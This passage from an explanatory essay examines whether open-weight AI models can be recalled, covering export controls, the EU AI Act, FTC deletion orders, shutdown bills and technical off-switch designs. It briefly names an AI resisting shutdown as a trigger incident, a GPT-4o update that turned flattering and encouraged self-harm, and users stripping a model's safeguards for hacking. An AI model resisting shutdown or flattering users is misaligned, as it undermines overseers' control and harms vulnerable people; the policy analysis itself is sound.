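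It is unsettled whether someone who types a prompt and reads the answer has received an "export". Rozenshtein points out that the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers. A control on the weights alone would therefore have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but not its ordinary users, so the order had to cover access to the running model, and that kind of control has a weaker legal basis. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

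Restoring the models was about as easy as disabling them. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5 for selected government organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and customers had access again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had added guardrails that blocked some cybersecurity queries and sent them to a weaker model. The guardrails applied to every user, and some soon complained that Fable 5 had become worse at routine coding and biology questions.

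Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but this was a withdrawal rather than a recall of the weights, because customers had never held copies of the files.

If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, the letter would have arrived three days later, too late to prevent copying. Microsoft left WizardLM 2 online for only a few hours, and users still re-uploaded it. Anthropic could have closed its download page and hosted service, but the people most determined to misuse the model would already have had a copy without the guardrails the company later added.

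The shutdown also gave businesses that had just lost Fable 5 a new reason to want model weights on their own machines, where nobody else could switch them off. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, under the permissive MIT license. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Z.ai marketed the model on the promise of borderless access. Z.ai must have prepared the release before the order, so the timing was probably luck.

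### What the EU can request

The EU's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to have a model recalled. The official text, on the Commission's *Article 93* page, applies to providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the European market. The Commission may ask them to meet their ordinary obligations, such as documenting the model; to reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has identified; or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

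The request is backed by fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. He describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as measures for the most extreme cases, but the legal text requires only that a recall be "necessary and appropriate". The condition that an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" applies only to requests to reduce a risk.

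The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model that poses a systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

Article 93 makes no exception for open-weight models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers, uploading a model to a public hub is one way of putting it on the market, so giving the weights away doesn't place a developer outside the Act. But what the provider can do depends heavily on who has the weights.

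| Request | Provider of a hosted model | Provider of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Refuse access to some or all users in the EU | Block or screen downloads from its own pages |
| Withdraw | Stop offering the model in the EU | Delete its own pages and end any hosted version |
| Recall | Switch the model off for existing customers | Ask hubs to remove copies and holders to delete them |

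A provider of an open-weight model could fully comply with a request to restrict or withdraw it, but this would have little effect on mirrored copies. It is harder to say what complying with a recall request would mean, because the Act defines recall for AI systems in the hands of deployers, while Article 93 applies the term to models. The definition is based on a measure's aim rather than its result, so on a generous reading, an unsuccessful attempt to disable copies might satisfy it.

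A provider acting in good faith would have several things to do:

1. Close its own pages, but keep the account name so that no attacker can register it.

2. Publish a notice explaining the danger, and write to everyone who gave contact details to get the model.

3. Send hubs the content hashes of the withdrawn files and a list of known derivatives.

4. Offer a safer replacement, which would give users some reason to switch.

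These measures are all cheap, and together they go well beyond anything Meta, Microsoft or Runway did. They would still depend on the cooperation of people who have no obligation to the provider. If the license is irrevocable, the provider can't even tell those people that they have lost the right to use or share the model.

The Commission would struggle to recall a model without acting through its provider. Someone who re-uploads a model has not developed it, so is not obviously a provider. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Quantizing or merging a model takes a tiny fraction of that. Most mirrors and derivatives therefore have no provider of their own to whom the Commission could send a request. Other EU laws let authorities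 order hosts to remove illegal content, but a copy uploaded under a valid license isn't clearly illegal just because the Commission has asked the developer to recall the model.

Fining a provider for the copies it couldn't reach would be difficult too. The Act allows fines for intentional or negligent failures, and a provider that had taken all the steps above could argue that its failure was neither. The Commission could more easily fine a provider that had refused to take down its own page, or that had released the model in breach of its safety obligations. Fines for such a breach might deter future careless releases, but they wouldn't undo the current one.

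The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, and doesn't appear to have requested the recall of any model in the four months since. Writing in May, Christoph left open whether the AI Office would begin with routine information requests or wait for a specific failure, and thought the office had too few staff for its duties. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* describes draft procedural rules that would let officials inspect a provider's weights and hosting infrastructure. Such inspections would help officials evaluate a model or check that a provider had switched it off, but wouldn't help them find copies held by anyone else.

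### Orders to delete a model that one company holds

American regulators have gone further than the EU and ordered companies to destroy models. The California company Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had also used some users' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. A 2021 settlement required it to delete the former users' photos and any models and algorithms it had built from users' photos and videos.

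The FTC had great advantages here because it was dealing with one company, which had a known address and faced heavy penalties for breaking the order. Everalbum also did not want to make the weights public, because they were a business asset. Even so, deletion depended partly on trust, since an employee could have kept a copy and the agency might never have found out.

The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid came closer to a recall. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The settlement required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to delete theirs. A company can carry out such an order when the third parties are a few suppliers under contract. If the FTC had imposed the same terms on Runway, the company could have told its business partners to delete their copies of Stable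 Diffusion 1.5, but it had no list of the people who had downloaded the model anonymously.

These orders responded to how the companies had obtained and used people's data, so they would suit the complaint about Stable Diffusion 1.5's training images better than critics' worries about what GLM-5.3 can do. In both cases the agency would have the same trouble with copies.

### Shutdown duties that stop at the developer's own machines

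SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". An early version referred to all copies and derivatives of a model without clearly limiting the duty to those under the developer's control. Supporters of open models objected that developers could not guarantee the shutdown of copies on other people's computers, so the duty would amount to a ban on publishing powerful models.

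In the final bill, lawmakers narrowed the definition of a full shutdown to stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for other reasons, mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost and did not account for how people deployed them.

The amendment made the duty possible to fulfil but removed most of its value for open-weight models. A developer could have complied by switching off its own servers while the published weights kept running elsewhere. The original wording at least addressed this problem, because a developer unable to shut down its model would have had to consider that before publishing. Whether this justifies what critics called a ban depends on how dangerous the models are, and lawmakers in 2024 had little evidence that they were dangerous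 enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Ted Lieu in July 2026, applies only to companies that run a model and offer it through a hosted or similar service. It covers them if they earn at least $500 million a year from the model and the computing power used to develop it cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to stop the model, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, such as the model resisting a shutdown or causing ten deaths, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to act, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

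A company that only published weights would fall outside the bill. One that also ran the model for customers, as many do, would probably have to shut down only that service. The bill requires the Secretary to consider how a developer makes its weights available when updating the definitions, so later rules might cover more companies, but those companies would still have no way to comply. Anyone under a shutdown order would also have to preserve the weights, presumably so that investigators could study what went wrong. That requirement is sensible for a hosted model, and it shows that the drafters were thinking about stopping a service rather than erasing a file.

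### Export controls after publication

US export law mostly does not control public information. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of some AI models on the list of controlled technology for the first time. The control applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce issues export controls on advanced computing chips* explains that it did not cover open-weight models. The rule exempted any model that was "published", meaning that the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on.

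*The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the rule largely symbolic because of such exemptions. That criticism is fair if the rule was meant to keep powerful models away from rivals in general, since a developer could escape the control by giving its model to everybody, but less fair if the aim was to stop foreign governments from acquiring weights that American companies wanted to keep secret. An article on Just Security, a national security law site, defends the exemption, arguing that attempts to limit access to public models would probably be "porous and ineffective". It cites the backlash against SB 1047 as part of the reason the rule left those models out. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before most of it had taken effect.

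In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". After publication, a chokepoint has to be something else that people need in order to use the weights, because the weights themselves can be freely copied.

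Restricting access to chips is the most obvious option. A large model needs expensive hardware to serve many users, and the United States already restricts exports of the most advanced chips. A foreign group with the weights but few chips could still run the model, but more slowly or for fewer people. That limit might matter a great deal to a government that wants to run thousands of copies at once, but it would hardly affect someone whose model fits on a laptop.

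People without chips can rent them from cloud companies, so those companies are another possible chokepoint. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers doubted whether existing law covered such use. If the Commerce Department decides that existing law does cover it, as the Fable 5 order may imply, Mayer Brown expects the consequences to reach well beyond a few developers. The department might then be able to require a license before a cloud company ran a particular open-weight model for foreign customers. It could not impose that requirement on a Chinese cloud company using its own chips.

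A government could also forbid businesses to use a model. In a July 2026 statement on the company's website, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said US officials were reportedly considering such a ban for Chinese open-weight models. He opposed it because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". People raised much the same objection to Meta's takedowns. Amodei had a commercial interest in the subject, though the ban he opposed would have hurt his competitors.

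All these measures make weights harder to use but don't delete any copies. They work best against large models, which need many chips, and large organizations, which have something to lose. They have almost no effect on small models run on private computers.

Export controls would be far more effective just before publication, when one company still has the only copies. But in the United States, a licensing system for publishing weights could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects the source code of encryption software, which the government had subjected to export controls. Unlike source code, weights are not written by a programmer, which weakens a developer's claim to copyright. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether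 weights count as speech but recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system.

### What officials and experts think

Few dispute that publishing weights is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release. Amodei writes that released weights "cannot be withdrawn", and the law firm Mishcon de Reya makes the same point about downloads in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. OpenAI also acknowledged this danger when it published its gpt-oss models, though it presumably had less reason to stress it then than a company that only sells hosted models.

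People disagree about how governments should respond to the fact that released weights can't be recalled. In its 2024 report, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights then, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, and there was still little documented harm from LLaMA, then more than a year old. But waiting has an unusual drawback when release is permanent. If monitoring shows that a published model is dangerous, the government can restrict the next one but can't recall the one already released.

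Policy has since moved towards checking models before release. On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Fable 5 order, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, and the government set up a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models before their release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the government can threaten a company with immediate export controls. That threat is strong when the company hosts its model, because it could lose its customers immediately. If a company has already published its weights, the government would have to threaten something else, such as the company's future releases or chip supply.

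Amodei would make safety testing mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and use the results to judge whether an open release is too risky. He says testing would have to be global to be effective, and even the Chinese government would have to take part. A strict American system alone would not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing an equally capable model, which Americans could download the same day.

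## Could weights be released in a form that can be switched off later?

A developer can reliably switch off a model after release only by holding back something the model needs to run, such as a key, a protected machine or part of the model itself. Google supplies its Gemini models in sealed machines that customers can keep in their own buildings, but those customers can't inspect, change or copy the weights, so Gemini is not an open-weight model in the ordinary sense.

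### Why a built-in check fails

A developer can't recall a released model by packaging it with a program that asks the developer's server for permission before each answer. The server could refuse, but *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) shows that anyone who has the files can find the line of code that checks for permission, delete it and run the original model. An expiry date fails for the same reason, and the holder can also set the computer's clock back.

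Anyone who has the complete weights and controls the computer can run them with a program that omits any check meant to switch them off. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI on phones, describes the same weakness in apps that tie a model to a license, because the code that enforces the license runs on the user's own device.

Cheng and colleagues want to build the check so deeply into the model's calculations that removing it would ruin the model. In their ideal version, the user's computer turns each question into a short code and sends only that code to the owner, who returns a permission that works for that question alone. Without the permission, the model gives poor answers. The owner could switch the model off by no longer issuing permissions, and would never need to read the questions.

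One paper proves that weights can be released in a form that can be switched off later if indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works, can be applied to the model. The paper treats this as an ideal that practical designs can only approximate. It also proves that no scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorized answers, because the attacker can train a copy on those answers. In its analysis, the sufficient number of answers grows with the model's complexity and with 1/*ε*<sup>2</sup>, where *ε* is the average squared error the attacker will accept, so halving *ε* makes that number about four times as large.

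OML 1.0, the version that was built, has no off switch. It uses a kind of watermark to catch companies that serve the model without authorization, and those companies lose a deposit. If a company fails to authorize 10 percent of its queries, 50 secret tests would have about a 99.5 percent chance of catching it (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>). That could deter a business that has signed a license, but somebody running the model privately would never face the tests.

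### Weights that run only inside protected hardware

Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner and operating system can't read. A developer could use it as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer's machine.

2. The chip sends the developer a signed report on the software in its protected area, which shows whether anyone has altered it.

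3. If the report is in order, the developer supplies the key, and the chip decrypts and runs the model inside the protected area.

4. To switch the model off, the developer refuses to supply the key again. The design must therefore make the chip forget the key from time to time.

In 2024 Cheng and colleagues thought protected hardware was unsuitable for large models because most of them run on GPUs, and GPUs with this protection were not yet commercially available, though they are now. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) assumes an attacker who runs the data center, shares the machine or has physical access to it. In its tests, protected models ran almost as fast as unprotected ones after changes to software and settings.

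Google's sealed machines use this kind of protection. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a version that the cloud company Cirrascale offers on a Dell server with eight GPUs. The customer can own the server and run it with no connection to Google or the internet. The server keeps the weights only in temporary memory, and Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone". If somebody tampers with the protection, the machine shuts down and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

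A connected machine of this kind could be nearly as easy to switch off as a hosted model. A disconnected one can't receive an order to stop, so Google would have to wait for the power to go off or get the machine back. Cirrascale already collects and wipes servers when its most cautious customers want a newer model. This resembles an ordinary product recall because the customer is known and there is a physical object to return.

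*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) said in November that encryption and hardware keys had not yet been demonstrated for open-weight models at the frontier. The example of Gemini suggests that the remaining obstacle is less the size of the model than the need to run it on machines the developer trusts. People who download open-weight models use all sorts of computers, most of them unsuitable. According to *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), the protected areas on consumer devices have too little memory and computing power for a whole language model, and designs that move disguised weights outside those areas can leak information about the original weights.

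The protection also depends on the hardware being secure. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for phones, assumes an attacker who can read the device's ordinary memory and storage, but excludes physical attacks on the protected memory.

Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers, would remove the need to trust the hardware. The user would run the encrypted model and get an encrypted answer that only the owner could decrypt, so the owner could switch the model off by refusing to decrypt its answers. But Cheng and colleagues estimate that this would slow a model by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. A model that normally takes 0.031 seconds to produce a token would take between 31 seconds and 52 minutes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of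 weights. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model has 20.9 billion.

### Models with a missing part

A developer could instead distribute part of a model and keep the rest. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the user has the first and last few layers and the provider keeps the middle ones, which contain most of the weights.

1. The user's computer runs the question through the first layers and sends the resulting numbers to the provider.

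2. The provider's server runs them through the middle layers and returns the result.

3. The user's computer runs the last layers, which produce one token, and the process starts again for the next.

The model stops working as soon as the provider stops responding. The main drawback is delay, because every token requires a round trip to the server. At 50 milliseconds each, these trips would add 25 seconds to a 500-token answer.

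A user might get around this by training replacements for the missing layers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts of small models, but that researchers don't yet know how the difficulty changes with the size of the model or the share of it that is missing. Most work on split models has had other aims, such as running large models on small devices.

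*SLIP* (2024) keeps selected pieces of critical layers on a trusted machine and puts the rest on an untrusted one. If the model can be divided safely and certain other assumptions hold, the messages between the machines reveal no more about the hidden part than the model's answers do. An attacker could still train a copy on those answers.

The provider's control can also conflict with the user's privacy. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) considers a 32-layer model in which the user runs the early layers and a server runs the rest. If the user runs only two or three layers, the provider can easily reconstruct the user's text from the numbers it receives. If the user runs 30, reconstructing the text is difficult, but the user's device does more than 90 percent of the computing. The provider also withholds only two layers in that case, which would probably be easier for a determined user to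 replace.

### Weights that need a key

A third approach is to damage the weights and give approved users a key that repairs them. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the key lists the positions and original values of a small number of especially important weights. The developer changes those weights in the distributed file until the model is useless. A user with the key puts the original values back, which restores the model's full abilities.

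This protects against someone who has the file but not the key, but it doesn't stop an approved user from posting the key or the repaired model online. The developer also can't make anyone damage the weights again, so it can't cut off people who already have a repaired copy.

Keeping the key in hardware makes it harder to share. *LLA* (2025) describes altered weights that work properly only on an AI chip containing the right key, with negligible loss of speed. But someone has to manufacture those chips, and a chip that a customer already owns would keep working unless the provider could cancel its key. Clifford and Saravanan (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, avoid special keys by tying a model to characteristics of particular hardware, such as how many clock cycles a calculation takes. They aim to make the model inconvenient to use on other machines, and accept that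 major changes to it might get around the lock.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, let anyone run the model, but slowly. Part of each layer calculates

*y* = *W* · *f*(*z* + *b*) + *c*,

where *z* depends on the input, *W*, *b* and *c* are weights, and *f* is a fixed curve. Wang and colleagues replace the curve with a Taylor series, a sum of powers of (*z* − *z*<sub>0</sub>) that closely matches the curve near a typical value *z*<sub>0</sub>. They multiply *W* into the series and publish only the combined numbers, so users can calculate *y* without seeing the three original sets of weights. Each extra term makes the result more accurate and the model slower.

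| Model | Seconds per token, original | Seconds per token, protected | Average test score, original | Average test score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.031 | 0.134 (4.3 times as long) | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.030 | 0.262 (8.7 times as long) | 0.461 | 0.460 |

The delay is meant to discourage large-scale unauthorized use, but somebody with nine times as many chips could do the same amount of work. Wang and colleagues tested the protection by trying to relearn the hidden weights through further training. The resulting Mistral model scored only 0.078. A year later, in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) recovered original weights from the published numbers.

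Even if the protection had held, Taylor Unswift would not have allowed a recall. The slow version runs offline without permission, and approved users receive the original weights.

### What users would give up

Whether these models still count as open-weight depends partly on the definition. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of models with downloadable weights, and one is that the developer can't revoke access. By that standard, a model with a working off switch isn't open-weight. Casper and colleagues also conclude that split, hardware-locked and homomorphically encrypted models aren't open-weight, because users can't run the full model independently.

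| Design | Private? | Works offline? | Can users modify it? | Can the provider switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed machine | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes | No | Yes, though not remotely if disconnected |
| Homomorphic encryption | The owner decrypts the answers | No | No | Yes |
| Split model | Only partly | No | Only the user's own layers | Yes |
| Key given to the user | Yes | Yes | Yes, once repaired | No |
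| Taylor Unswift | Yes | Yes | Only with difficulty | No |

A bank or hospital that wants a model mainly to keep its data on its own premises might lose little by choosing a sealed machine. A sealed machine might also have suited Mistral's early customers, and an employee could not simply have uploaded Miqu from it. But a sealed machine is of little use to a researcher who wants to study the weights, or to a hobbyist who wants to adapt a model and share the result.

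*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a less restrictive method, which makes further training more expensive but still lets people inspect the model and run it wherever they like. Because people can run the model freely, the method can't be used to switch it off.

### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can also delay publishing the weights, since that step is irreversible. In a staged release, a developer gives access to a few testers, then to more people through a hosted service, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming has turned up. In 2019, for example, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), and released it later that year.

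Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights after finishing its safety tests. Their framework recommends restricted or staged release for models with tolerable but significant risks, and no release for models that cross its red lines.

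In the early stages, the developer can still switch the model off because it has the only copies of the weights. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, a model hosted by OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version after outsiders found that an update had made the model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm.

A single leak can defeat a first stage that gives out the complete files, as Meta's application process for LLaMA did. If each recipient independently has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is about 2 percent with 20 recipients and 63 percent with 1,000. Tse and colleagues list "controlled download for approved users" as one way to avoid the full risk of an open release. LLaMA's history suggests that such downloads are safe only for very small groups, and that early testers should use a hosted model wherever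 possible.

Staged release helps only if the tests reveal what people could do with the model after modifying it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it for harm before release to see how dangerous it could become. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, but by early October people had removed its safeguards and advertised a version for hacking. The staged release may have given defenders time to prepare, which is one reason the American AI company Thinking Machines gives for staged releases in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. However, there is little evidence of how much that time helped.

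Some models might never reach full public release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers may eventually limit some weights to verified users. If those users received ordinary files, the weights could leak, as LLaMA's did. Sealed hardware could reduce that risk. Casper and colleagues see hardware locks and split models as possible intermediate stages, though they expect hardware locks to be useful only in niche cases. During such a stage, outside testers could run a model on their own premises for a few months while the developer decided whether to publish it.
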